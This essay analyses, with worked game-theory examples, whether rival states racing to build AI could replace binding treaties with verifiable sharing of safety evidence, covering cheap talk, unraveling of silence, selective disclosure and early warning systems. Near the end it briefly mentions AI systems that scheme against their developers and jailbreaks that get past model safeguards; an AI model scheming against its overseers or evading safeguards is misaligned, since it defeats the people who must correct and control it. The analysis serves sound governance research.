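# Sharing safety evidence between rival states in a technology race: can verifiable disclosure replace binding commitments?

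## What could disclosure do that a binding promise would otherwise do?

In a technology race, states compete to be first to develop a technology that each expects to bring it power. Some of these technologies endanger the state that builds them and everyone else. A pathogen can escape from a weapons laboratory, and an artificial intelligence (AI) system that its makers cannot control could do harm far beyond the country that built it. A shared disaster risk is the chance of an accident that harms every state, whoever caused it. States that face such a risk may all prefer a slower and more careful contest, but they may race anyway because each fears that a rival will overtake it if it slows down.

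The usual remedy for a technology race between rival states is a treaty. A more modest one is for a state to show its rival evidence about its own technology, such as test results and accident reports, in a form the rival can check. Most past examples involve nuclear, missile and biological weapons. The main present case is AI, where the United States and China are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that could replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, reports broad agreement among its contributors that traditional arms control suits AGI badly, partly because inspectors would need deep access to military and economic secrets. If treaties are that hard to get, it matters how much of what they do could be achieved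 by sharing evidence alone.

### Why a promise of restraint fails

The standard account of the difficulty comes from the political scientist James Fearon, whose *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a bargain but neither can rely on it, because at least one would gain by breaking it. Within a country, courts and police punish people who break contracts, but no authority has that power over states, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy.

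Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Yet neither can credibly promise to keep the peace. Repeated dealings often make cooperation possible, but they do not help here because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate.

Suppose two states each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or hold back. Holding back means going slowly enough to test the technology and fix its faults. The table gives the value of each outcome to the state making the choice, and the same table applies to the rival's choice. The values are illustrative and are not estimates for any real race.

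| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 5 | 3 |

If its rival holds back, a state gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 3 by racing and 0 by holding back. Both states therefore race and get 3, although both would have gotten 4 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Changing what a state believes about its rival doesn't help, because racing is the better choice even when the state is certain that its rival will hold back.

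A binding commitment is a promise of restraint that carries a penalty large enough to deter a state from breaking it. The penalty lowers the payoff from racing. In the example, any penalty above 1 removes the gain from racing against a rival that holds back, and a penalty above 3 makes restraint the better choice even against a rival that races.

However, someone has to impose the penalty. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum post that applies Fearon's argument to AI, OscarD (2025) notes that states mainly punish treaty-breakers by shunning them and by cutting trade and military cooperation. He argues that the first state to build a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, might become strong enough to ignore these punishments. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly argue that no realistic commitment could outweigh the stakes when a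 state believes its survival depends on the outcome of the race. Both arguments assume that the winner gains a very large and sudden advantage. If the advantage were smaller, sanctions might still deter states from breaking a treaty.

### Talk, evidence and binding promises

A state that wants its rival to slow down can offer words, evidence or a binding commitment.

| Offer | Can the rival check it? | What deters a false offer or a breach? |
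|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | No | Nothing |
| Verifiable disclosure | Yes, for whatever the sender shows | A false result fails the check, but nothing punishes later racing |
| Binding commitment | The rival must be able to detect a breach | A penalty larger than the gain from racing |

Cheap talk is a claim that takes no sacrifice to make and that nobody can check. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one of them, and showed that cheap talk can bring about partial coordination, but not complete coordination if the firms' interests conflict even slightly. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject the views that talk generally leads to good outcomes and that it is never credible. Much depends on whether the speaker's interests match the listener's.

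*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), part of a game theory course at MIT, describes a case in which talk carries no information because the speaker wants the same action from the listener whatever the truth is. The example above has this form. A state that plans to hold back wants its rival to hold back, since it then gets 4 rather than 0. A state that plans to race wants the same thing, since it then gets 5 rather than 3. Both would say "we will hold back if you do", so the rival learns nothing from hearing it. Warnings about the technology have the same problem, because a government that meant to race alone would be glad to persuade its rival that racing is deadly.

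Verifiable disclosure means showing evidence that the receiver can check, so the sender can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. An example is a test result that the rival's own experts can reproduce. A minister's statement that the national laboratories test their systems with care is cheap talk, because the rival cannot check it. Even with verifiable disclosure, a state may practise selective disclosure, which means showing some true results and withholding others.

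Real offers do not always fit under one heading. Katzke and Futerman treat a public pledge as a weak commitment device, because a government that breaks its pledge loses some credibility. In the example, that loss would matter little unless it were greater than 1.

### What evidence of danger changes

Now suppose tests show that if either or both states race, there is a 40% chance of disaster, which is worth 0 to both. Suppose too that both states see and accept the results. Racing is now worth 60% of what it was, so the value of racing alone falls from 5 to 3 and the value of joint racing falls from 3 to 1.8.

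| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 1.8 |

Restraint is now the better response to a rival that holds back, because it yields 4 rather than 3, but racing is still the better response to a rival that races, because it yields 1.8 rather than 0. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the other will also hold back.

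Let *p* be the probability a state assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 1.8(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 1.8/2.8, or about 64%, so the state should hold back if *p* is higher than that and race if it is lower.

A state needs less confidence in its rival as the danger rises. At a 30% chance of disaster it needs to be about 81% sure of its rival, and at 60% only about 38% sure. Below 20%, no degree of confidence is enough, and the states are back in a prisoner's dilemma. So a disclosure that raises both states' estimate of the danger from 5% to 15% would be alarming but would not change what either does.

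The 20% comes from comparing what a state can gain by defecting (5 rather than 4) with what it loses in a disaster (0 rather than 4). *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, makes the same comparison for superintelligence. If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the chance of disaster has to exceed 50% before the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. If disaster is nine times as bad, 10% is enough. The post replies to writers who consider the race inescapable, one of whom put the threshold well above 50%. The two sides disagree partly about how bad a disaster would be compared with winning, which test results cannot settle.

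Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, put the same reasoning in general form. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If one country accelerates and the other does not, the careful country still has a chance *x*, below one half, of finishing first. Acceleration by either country costs both of them *c*, which stands for catastrophe. The result is a prisoner's dilemma when

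(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and an assurance game when *c* is the larger. The left side is the expected gain from accelerating while the other country does not. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, likewise finds that adding shared catastrophic risks to a race could create conditions for cooperation.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards. Disclosure would have to create that agreement. Suppose that, in the example, only one state knows of the 40% danger. The other still believes the original numbers, so it races. The informed state can foresee this and races too, because racing gives it 1.8 and holding back gives it 0. Showing its evidence would give it a chance of 4 instead of a sure 1.8, so it has a good self-interested reason to disclose.

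The decisive factor is how much danger governments perceive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, treats the perceived cost of losing control of an AI as the variable that determines which strategic game the states are playing. It also describes a case in which the leading state finds it rational to pause but the lagging state does not, because it sees a chance to overtake. Evidence that persuades one state to pause may therefore not persuade its rival.

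### Safety evidence and capability evidence

The 40% figure in the example is safety evidence, a term that covers test results, incident reports and arguments about how likely a system is to cause harm. Capability evidence concerns how powerful a system is, or how close a state is to finishing it. In the RAND inequality, safety evidence bears on *c*, the shared cost, while capability evidence bears on *x*, the careful country's chance of still coming first, and on *A* − *B*, the value of winning rather than losing. Under the same payoffs, the confidence that restraint requires equals the left side of the inequality divided by *c*. Evidence of greater danger raises *c* and so lowers the required confidence, while evidence that the technology is more decisive than expected raises it.

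The two can therefore cancel out. Suppose the danger stays at 40%, but the same disclosure also persuades both states that winning alone would be worth 7 instead of 5. Racing alone is then worth 4.2, which is more than 4, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a similar objection from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He argues that governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that a lag of months could leave them behind for good. He concludes that any arms control arrangement would be extremely unstable.

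Evidence of danger is harder to separate from evidence of military usefulness in practice than in a mathematical model. A test in which an AI system breaks into a well-defended computer network is evidence of both. OscarD thinks more common knowledge about capabilities would probably reduce the risk of war, but concedes that a government that learned more about a rival's progress could become more worried and more willing to strike.

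A state that shares evidence of its capabilities can also lose the advantage it reveals. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even. Japan was willing to compromise, and a better-informed Russia might have offered more. But Fearon observes that the Russians had no reason to believe mere announcements about the quality of Japan's army, and that if Japan had explained how it planned to win, it would have been less likely to win. Safety evidence can have the same drawback when a test result exposes a weakness or a method, but a general finding that a technology is hazardous reveals less than a war plan does.

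### What evidence cannot hold in place

Once both states accept the 40% estimate, each still has to believe that the other will hold back. Fearon wrote that a stag hunt "would seem easily resolved by communication", and he found it farfetched that two states would fail if coordination were really the only problem. He has a point, since a state whose promise is believed can expect the other to hold back, and it then does better by keeping its promise (4) than by breaking it (3). But each government must know that the other also rates the danger highly, and announcements can't establish this, because a government that privately put the danger at 5% would make the same announcement as one that put it at 40%. Talk is likely to be more useful after checkable evidence has shown both sides that they share the fear.

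Evidence about conduct, such as records showing that a rival has not begun a forbidden project, can then raise confidence further. Katzke and Futerman distinguish this from commitment because verification leaves the payoffs unchanged, and each side would still race if the other did. Verification works because neither side wants to race first and a breach would be visible. Disclosure can thus change what a state believes about the danger and about its rival, but it adds no penalty for breaking a promise.

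The missing penalty matters when circumstances change. Suppose both states are holding back and one discovers that the danger is only 10%. Racing alone is now worth 4.5 to it, more than the 4 it gets from restraint. A binding commitment with a penalty above 1 would still deter it from racing, but its earlier disclosures would not, even if they were honest. If it published the new result, its rival would start to race as well, and each would get 2.7. Its best course is to withhold the result and race in secret, so a halt in test results may be a sign that a state is racing.

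## What does a rival conclude from silence?

When a government stops publishing test results, its rival has to judge which explanation is most likely: the government is hiding bad results, has nothing new to report, or is protecting a secret. Economists first studied a simplified case in which staying silent doesn't protect anyone, because everyone takes silence to mean the worst possible news.

### How silence becomes bad news

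Suppose a safety test grades a state's system from 1 (very dangerous) to 5 (very safe), and a rival considers all five grades equally likely. The state knows its grade, and the rival knows that it does. The state cannot fake the grade, and showing it has no drawback in itself. The state wants the rival to rate its system as highly as possible.

If every state kept quiet, the rival would assume the average grade, which is 3. A state with a 4 or 5 does better by showing its result, so it discloses. The rival then knows that a silent state has a 1, 2 or 3, and lowers its estimate to 2. That gives a state with a 3 a reason to disclose, which lowers the estimate to 1.5, and then a state with a 2 discloses as well. Only states with a 1 stay silent, so the rival can infer their grade. Economists call this process unraveling.

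*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller of apples to show what buyers should conclude from silence. Each box holds up to 100 apples, and buyers cannot see inside. The seller may not lie, but he may say as little as he likes. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" must mean exactly six, so the seller gains nothing by being vague. Likewise, if a government truthfully reported passing "at least half" of its safety tests, a rival should conclude that it passed exactly half.

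In the same year, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman and a buyer in *Good News and Bad News*. Applied to the grades, his proof is that a state with grade *g* can always show it, so it will never stay silent if silence would lead the rival to estimate a grade below *g*. The rival therefore never underestimates a grade. Because a rational rival's estimates must also be right on average, it never overestimates one either, and so it ends up knowing every grade. Milgrom uses the term "extreme skepticism" for the buyer's assumption that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavourable.

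Grossman found that the seller would disclose everything without being forced to, even though he assumed that the buyer and seller would never deal with each other again, which gives the seller the strongest motive to mislead. However, he also assumed that the law lets a buyer return a diamond that weighs less than the seller guaranteed. States have no court to enforce such a guarantee, so only the rival's own checks can prevent lies.

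Milgrom's proof also requires that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding information. In effect, he wrote, the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested studying the case where the buyer doesn't know how much the salesman knows, but did not pursue it. Rival states usually don't know how much safety evidence the other has.

### Missing evidence

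Satellites may detect a missile test, but outsiders can't observe a safety test that runs on a computer, so a rival may not know whether a silent state has a result to hide. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) lists this uncertainty among the known obstacles to unraveling and credits it to a 1985 paper by Dye. Jung and Kwon took up the same problem in 1988. A state that has not tested its system can say so, but a state with a failed test would say the same.

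Suppose 60 of 100 states have safe systems and 40 have unsafe ones, so a rival that knows nothing else puts the chance that any one system is safe at 60%. Each state has a test result with probability 0.8, the results are always correct, and states disclose only good ones. Of the 60 states with safe systems, 48 have a result and disclose it, while 12 have nothing to disclose. All 40 states with unsafe systems stay silent. Only 12 of the 52 silent states therefore have safe systems, so the rival should put the chance that a silent state's system is safe at 12/52, or about 23%.

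If states have a result with probability 0.3, only 18 safe states can show one. The other 42 are silent along with the 40 unsafe states, and the figure is 42/82, or about 51%. In general, if *e* is the probability that a state has evidence, the belief after silence is

0.6(1 − *e*) / [0.6(1 − *e*) + 0.4]

This probability falls to zero when *e* is 1 (complete unraveling) and stays at 60% when *e* is 0. So what the rival concludes from silence depends on how much testing it thinks the other state does. If the rival would cut off cooperation with any state it thought more likely to be unsafe than safe, it would do so at 23% but not at 51%.

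Unsafe states benefit from this doubt. If one of them showed its failed test, the rival would be certain it was unsafe, so it prefers to be mistaken for a state with no result. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller in this position, whose product tests are occasionally inconclusive. He speaks up when he knows the product is good and keeps quiet when he knows it is bad, so buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller's test failed or was inconclusive. In the paper's model, the seller always withholds some information in equilibrium, when each side is responding as well as it can to the other.

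Missing evidence also stops unraveling partway down the five grades. If a fifth of states have no result, rivals come to infer a grade of about 2.1 from silence. States with a 3 or better still disclose, but those with a 1 or a 2 have no reason to.

The same arithmetic can discourage testing. Silence leaves the rival's belief at 60% if the rival knows that the state has run no tests, but lowers it to 23% or less if the rival knows that the state tests regularly. A government that expects a poor result may therefore prefer not to run the test, or to hide that it ran one. Either choice increases the shared danger, because the government knows less about its own system or has a stronger reason to withhold what it knows.

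### The cost of showing a result

Disclosure also has costs, an obstacle that Ali and colleagues trace to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). For example, a state's disclosure can expose a method or a weakness.

Suppose that this exposure is as bad for a state as losing 1.2 grades in the rival's estimate. When everyone is silent and the rival assumes a 3, only a state with a 5 gains by disclosing, because it ends up with the equivalent of a 3.8. The rival then lowers its estimate for silent states to 2.5, so a state with a 4 also gains by disclosing, with the equivalent of a 2.8. The rival lowers its estimate again, to 2, but a state with a 3 would get only 1.8 by disclosing, so it stays silent even though its result is better than the rival assumes.

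Security concerns also have a large effect in the example of the 100 states. Suppose again that 80% of states have evidence, but that half of the 48 states with good results keep them secret for security reasons. Then 36 safe states are silent instead of 12, while the number of silent unsafe states stays at 40. The chance that a silent state is safe rises from 23% to about 47% (36/76).

This figure depends on the rival's estimate of how often security is the real reason for silence. If the rival thinks that only a tenth of states with good results keep them secret, it will put the chance at about 30%. The rival can't settle the question by asking, because a state with a failed test can also say that its results are too sensitive to share. A technique that let states prove a result without exposing secrets would remove this excuse. It would help states with good evidence but make continued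 silence look worse, lowering the rival's estimate of the chance from 47% back towards 23%.

Some evidence is hard for the receiver to evaluate. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who would need to give a patient about four years of medical training to explain his research on ulcers. He shows that when buyers cannot easily verify quality, a seller can offer a warranty against something they can easily observe, such as a car breaking down. The equivalent between states would be a promise to pay for any accident, but that is a binding commitment and, like any other, needs someone to enforce it.

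### States that want to look weak or alarmed

Grossman's and Milgrom's models assume that a seller always wants buyers to think his product is good. Ali and colleagues point out that both models require every sender to want the receiver's beliefs to move in a particular direction. In a technology race, the rival may not know which direction the sender wants.

| What the state wants its rival to believe | Why it might want this | Results it would rather hide |
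|---|---|---|
| Its system is safe | The rival has less reason to fear an accident or demand a halt | Failed safety tests |
| It is strong | The rival is less likely to attack or try to overtake it | Poor performance |
| It is weak or far behind | The rival may relax its own efforts | Good performance |
| The technology is dangerous | The rival may slow down | Passed safety tests |

A state that wants to reassure its rival hides failed safety tests, while one that wants to frighten its rival into slowing down hides passed ones. Take the 100 states again, and suppose the rival knows that each has a test result. Half want to reassure and half want to alarm. The reassuring states hide 20 failures and the alarming states hide 30 passes, so 30 of the 50 silent states are safe. That is 60%, the same as the rival's initial estimate.

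Here silence carries no information, even though every state has evidence and can disclose it at no cost. If the rival thinks that three-quarters of states want to reassure it, silence is again evidence that a state is unsafe, but only moderate evidence. The states that want to reassure it hide 30 failures and the others hide 15 passes, so a third of the silent states are safe. Better monitoring of whether tests took place would not solve this problem, because the rival is uncertain about states' motives.

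Silence about capability results is also hard to interpret, because a government's decision to publish depends on its aims. If a state's AI system broke into a well-defended network in a test, a government that cared mainly about deterrence would publish the result, but one that cared mainly about calming its rival would not.

A state may also prefer that its rival remain unsure. Ali and colleagues study settings in which the side with private information never gains by revealing all of it. In one, a seller sets the price, and a buyer who proves how much the product is worth to her is charged that amount. In another, one side proposes a policy and the other can only accept or reject it. If the side with the veto proves what it wants, the proposer offers it terms barely better than no deal. A government that proved how much it feared the technology could suffer similarly, because its rival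 would learn how poor a bargain it would accept.

In such settings, Ali and colleagues find that, under some further conditions, the sender may disclose everything, nothing, or something in between. They also find that the sender gains almost nothing from fixing its disclosure policy in advance, since it can get very nearly the same result by choosing what to reveal once it knows the facts. How much the sender discloses depends on what the receiver expects, so theory alone cannot settle how two governments with little experience of reading each other's safety results will interpret silence.

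### Do people distrust silence enough?

Even when the conditions for unraveling hold, the receiver has to draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people do, using laboratory experiments with a simple game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then chose an action. Jin, Luca and Martin also asked both players about their beliefs, to compare people's expectations with their actions.

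Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers acted largely in line with their own beliefs, but many were not suspicious enough of silence when they lacked repeated feedback. Senders withheld bad news because they correctly expected receivers to judge silence too favourably, not simply because they misunderstood the game.

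If receivers in the five-grade example treat silence as a 2.5, states with a 1 or a 2 do better to hide their results, so the true average among silent states is 1.5. Receivers who eventually saw the hidden grades could correct their estimate, and their growing distrust would push states with a 2 to disclose. Without that feedback, the mistake persists because receivers don't learn that their estimate is too high.

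Governments seldom get such feedback, since what a rival's silence concealed may come out decades later or never. But a military planner has much more reason for suspicion than a laboratory participant, and may assume the worst because the consequences of being fooled are so serious. That would also be a mistake. If only 30% of states have evidence, a planner who assumes the worst puts the chance that a silent state is safe at zero, when the right figure is 51%. The experiment is good evidence that people do not learn to distrust silence just by thinking about the sender's motives, but weak evidence that governments in a race would trust silence too much.

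### Ambiguity and the harm of being able to disclose

A weak state may be safer if its rival cannot tell how strong it is. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why uncertainty protects the weak state and how the ability to disclose can remove that protection. The paper is about AI systems that give public advice, but the reasoning also applies to states. In the example, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. The table shows what each choice is worth to the two sides.

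| Attacker's choice | Worth to a strong defender | Worth to a weak defender | Worth to the attacker if the defender is strong | Worth to the attacker if the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0 | −10 | −2 | 3 |
| Minor attack | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| No attack | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

If the attacker cannot tell whether the defender is strong or weak, its average payoff is 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor attack and 1 from no attack. It therefore chooses a minor attack, and the defender gets 2 whichever kind it is. A weak defender would have gotten −10 if the attacker had known it was weak. A strong defender does slightly worse than the 3 it would have gotten if it could have proved its strength.

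Strategic ambiguity means deliberately leaving a rival in this kind of doubt, and Iraq's behaviour over its suspected weapons is a well-known case. In 2008, Baliga and Sjöström, and separately Meirowitz and Sartori, published analyses of why this can benefit a state. In the example, ambiguity works like insurance, because a state that does not yet know whether it will be strong or weak gives up a possible gain of 1 to avoid a possible loss of 12.

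A minor attack is the attacker's best choice only if it thinks the chance that the defender is strong is between 25% and about 67%. Below that range, the attacker launches a major attack, and above it, the attacker does not attack. A state may therefore be tempted to save the cost of arming and rely on its rival's doubt. But if the rival expects most states to do this, its estimate will fall below 25% and the doubt will no longer protect anyone.

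Now suppose the defender has an adviser that knows whether the defender is strong or weak, wants the best for it, and can reveal the truth publicly in a form the attacker can check. When the defender is strong, the adviser says so, because the attacker then stays away. When the defender is weak, the adviser has nothing useful to show, so it stays silent. But the attacker knows the adviser would have revealed strength, so it takes silence as proof of weakness and launches a major attack. The defender gets 3 half the time and −10 the other half, an average of −3.5 instead of 2.

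In Mattsson and colleagues' paper, the defender would be better off without the AI adviser, even though the adviser does nothing wrong. A government able to show checkable evidence of its own strength would face the same problem. As soon as a rival learns that a strong state could prove its strength, silence no longer protects a weak one.

The outcome depends on how reliably a strong defender can prove its strength. If it can do so half the time, the attacker still puts the chance that a silent defender is strong at one in three and launches only a minor attack. The defender's average payoff is then 2.25, slightly more than it gets with no ability to disclose. If a strong defender can prove its strength 80% of the time, that chance falls to one in six, the attacker responds to silence with a major attack, and the defender's average payoff drops to −3.8. In this example, the ability to disclose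 starts to lower the defender's average payoff once strong defenders can prove their strength more than two-thirds of the time.

The defender could avoid the harm by adopting a disclosure rule, a fixed policy on which results to show, before it knows the results. A rule of showing nothing would restore the payoff of 2. Ali and colleagues found almost no benefit in such rules, but they assumed that a sender never gains by revealing everything. Here a strong defender does gain, which also makes the rule difficult to keep. A defender that turns out to be strong gets 2 by staying silent and 3 by breaking the rule, so the attacker will believe in the rule only if something prevents a strong defender from revealing its results.

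## When does a chosen piece of evidence inform, and when does it mislead?

Even a genuine test result that the rival's experts have checked can mislead the rival if the state ran other tests and kept them secret. How much the rival should change its estimate depends on how the state chose that result.

### The value of knowing what was left out

Suppose a safe system passes a test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.5, and the rival initially thinks the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If the state names one test in advance and the system passes it, the rival should put the chance that the system is safe at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%.

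Now suppose the state runs ten independent tests in secret and shows the rival one pass. A safe system will almost certainly have a pass to show, but so will an unsafe one, which fails all ten tests only about once in a thousand times. The rival sees the same test report as before but learns almost nothing from it, so its estimate should stay at about 50%.

| What the rival sees | What it believes about other tests | Estimate that the system is safe |
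|---|---|---|
| One pass | There were none, and the state named this one in advance | 64% |
| One pass | The state picked it from two hidden tests | 57% |
| One pass | The state picked it from ten hidden tests | 50% |
| Seven passes | There were none | 98% |
| Seven passes | There were three more, all failures | 33% |
| Ten passes | There were none, and the state named all ten in advance | 99.7% |

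Each pass multiplies the odds of safety by 1.8 and each failure divides them by 5, so one failure cancels nearly three passes. A rival that takes seven passes for the whole record will see overwhelming evidence of safety. Once it learns of the three failures, it should think the system is probably unsafe, because a safe system passes nine tests out of ten on average.

If the rival knows that ten tests took place and sees seven passes, it can infer that the other three failed, unless the state might have another reason for withholding them. A list of planned tests, deposited before anyone runs them, may therefore be more useful to the rival than another batch of good results. A rival that is unsure how many tests there were should settle on an estimate between those it would reach for each possible number. If it thinks the state is equally likely to have run one test or ten, a single pass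 should bring its estimate to 56%.

Naming tests in advance does not help much if the tests are poor. If 99% of safe systems and 95% of unsafe ones pass a test, a pass raises the estimated chance that a system is safe only from 50% to 51%. A state could also name ten tests that are close copies of one another. If any system that passes one of them passes them all, and one pass raises the rival's estimate to 64%, ten passes should leave it at 64%.

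Selecting evidence can do damage even when the sender is not hostile. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) models a sender that wants the receiver to know the truth but also wants to persuade it, and finds that even a small wish to persuade can destroy much of the information when the sender cannot commit to a policy in advance. Two states that share a fear of accidents are in roughly this position, since each wants the other to understand the danger but also wants to look careful.

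Real disclosures also mix results that a rival can check with claims that it cannot. In *Verification Required* (2026), Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein ran tournaments in which AI agents made and judged claims about job applicants, insurance cases and used cars. The agents making claims could leave facts out, exaggerate points that nobody could check, or fabricate checkable ones at the risk of a penalty. They shifted between these tactics as the amount that could be checked changed. The experiment involved language models rather than governments, but it raises the concern that making some claims checkable may push a state towards misleading its rival about the rest.

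### Warnings that might be a trick

A state that wants its rival to slow down will look for failed safety tests to share rather than passed ones. A state that is behind could use the delay to catch up, and one that is ahead could keep its lead with less effort. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records that AI developers are already accused of using public warnings to win the race. Elon Musk is the usual example because he warned about AI while continuing to build it. According to the survey, Musk gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone made the accusation. The gift is some evidence that he was sincere, but a sincere person can still gain from a rival's delay.

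With the same test as before, a single failure on a test named in advance should raise the rival's estimate of danger from 50% to 83%. The estimate should rise only to 61% if the state picked the failure from ten hidden tests, and to 51% if it picked from thirty. A hand-picked failure is stronger evidence than a hand-picked pass here because safe systems rarely fail, but a state that runs enough tests can find a failure in almost any system.

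*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, addresses this suspicion. In its model, two competing AI laboratories each have a private early warning system. Each laboratory decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to disclose its warning evidence to the other. The public abstract gives the results without the equations, so the numbers below only illustrate the reasoning.

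One result is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap, in which laboratories set their risk threshold for acting too high because they fear losing their place in the race. Even a compelling warning then fails to bring about joint action. In engineering, hysteresis means that a system's response depends on where it started. Suppose a safety project lowers a laboratory's payoff by 1 but prevents a disaster in its own system that would lower it by 10. If the laboratory does the project alone, it also falls behind, which lowers its payoff by another 3. If it skips the project while its rival does it, it pulls ahead, which raises its payoff by 1.

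A laboratory will start the project only if it puts the chance of disaster above 40% when its rival is not doing the project, or above 20% when its rival is. Suppose neither is doing it, and a shared warning raises both laboratories' estimates from 10% to 35%. Neither will start, although each would lose only 1 if both did the project and can expect to lose 3.5 if neither does. If both were already doing the project, they would continue, and would stop only if the estimate fell below 20%. The same evidence can therefore leave two laboratories racing or keep them careful, depending on what they were doing when it arrived.

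The paper's other result is that a laboratory that selects its evidence to make a danger look worse can undermine trust in whatever the two laboratories share, and that a warning is most credible when the receiving laboratory is close to verifying the evidence for itself. The receiver's own tests matter so much because it knows how it chose them. If the rival that reached 61% after seeing a failure picked from ten then runs one comparable test itself, a failure raises its estimate to 88% and a pass lowers it to 46%. A sender that expects such a test soon also has less to gain by searching for an alarming result.

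If this is right, a warning will often be hardest to believe when it is most useful. The laboratory furthest ahead will often be the first to encounter a danger, at a time when its rival has no comparable system to test. By the time the rival can nearly check the claim, it has nearly built the dangerous system itself, so the warning gives it little time. The leader could speed up the check by helping its rival build a comparable system, but that would spread the capability it was warning about.

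One partial remedy is to wait for two sources. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes an alarm that would go off when, for example, the same kind of jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards) works on systems from two or more laboratories within one reporting period. No laboratory could set it off merely by exaggerating its own findings, but it also would not go off for a danger that only the leader had met. The early warning paper instead offers a procedure for scoring warnings. The procedure starts from a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) about AI systems that scheme against their developers.

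### From laboratories to states

Governments are planning their own warning systems. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should establish systems for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" (*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2025). The model's starting assumption of two rivals with private alarms therefore fits states reasonably well.

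The trap is probably worse for states, because a government that falls behind may think it is risking its security, while a laboratory loses customers. If the loss from falling behind is 7 instead of 3 in the example, a state will not act alone until it puts the chance of disaster above 80%. A state is deterred from exaggerating a warning mainly by the prospect that its rival will ignore the next one.

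Verifying a rival's evidence may be easier or harder for a government than for a company. A government can order its own laboratories to repeat a rival's test, if they have a comparable system, and it can use spies to find out whether the rival's private behaviour matches its public alarm. Companies mostly lack these means of checking. But a state can use secrecy laws to hide far more from a foreign government than a company can hide from others in its industry, because employees move between companies and companies buy each other's products.

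Honest mistakes are another difficulty. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes how American and Soviet early-warning systems several times falsely reported a nuclear attack by the other side. Those errors were dangerous because they put leaders under pressure to act quickly. A false warning about AI would call for delay, so a state that acted on it would lose time and perhaps its position in the race. But a rival that cannot distinguish honest errors from deception may treat both as deception.

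*When the world's at stake*, in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, outlines how two states might warn each other and be believed. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that show any tampering. A jointly run technical secretariat would compare narrow reports of chip use with chip inventories, and would ask for managed access if something looked wrong. This would bring each state closer to checking the other's claims, but it would require an institution much like a treaty body. According to the article, other countries that host chips and data centres would also have to cooperate.

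### Fixing the test before the result

If a state could bind itself to a disclosure rule, its rival would not have to guess what the state had left out. Economists call the study of such rules Bayesian persuasion, after a 2011 paper by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) explains that the theory simply assumes the sender can commit to a rule and the receiver knows it.

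Suppose 40 of a state's 100 systems are safe, and a rival will cooperate only if it thinks a system is at least 50% likely to be safe. With no evidence, the rival never cooperates. If the state always reveals whether a system is safe, the rival cooperates in 40 cases. But the state can get more cooperation by using a lenient test that passes all 40 safe systems and 40 of the 60 unsafe ones. A system that passes is exactly 50% likely to be safe, so the rival cooperates in 80 cases.

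The state has not deceived anyone, because the rival knows how lenient the test is and its estimates are right on average. But the rival gains nothing from those estimates, because half of the systems it accepts are unsafe and the harm from those cancels the benefit from the rest. Even a fully honest disclosure rule can therefore end up benefiting only the sender, which is a good reason for the rival to want a say in choosing the test.

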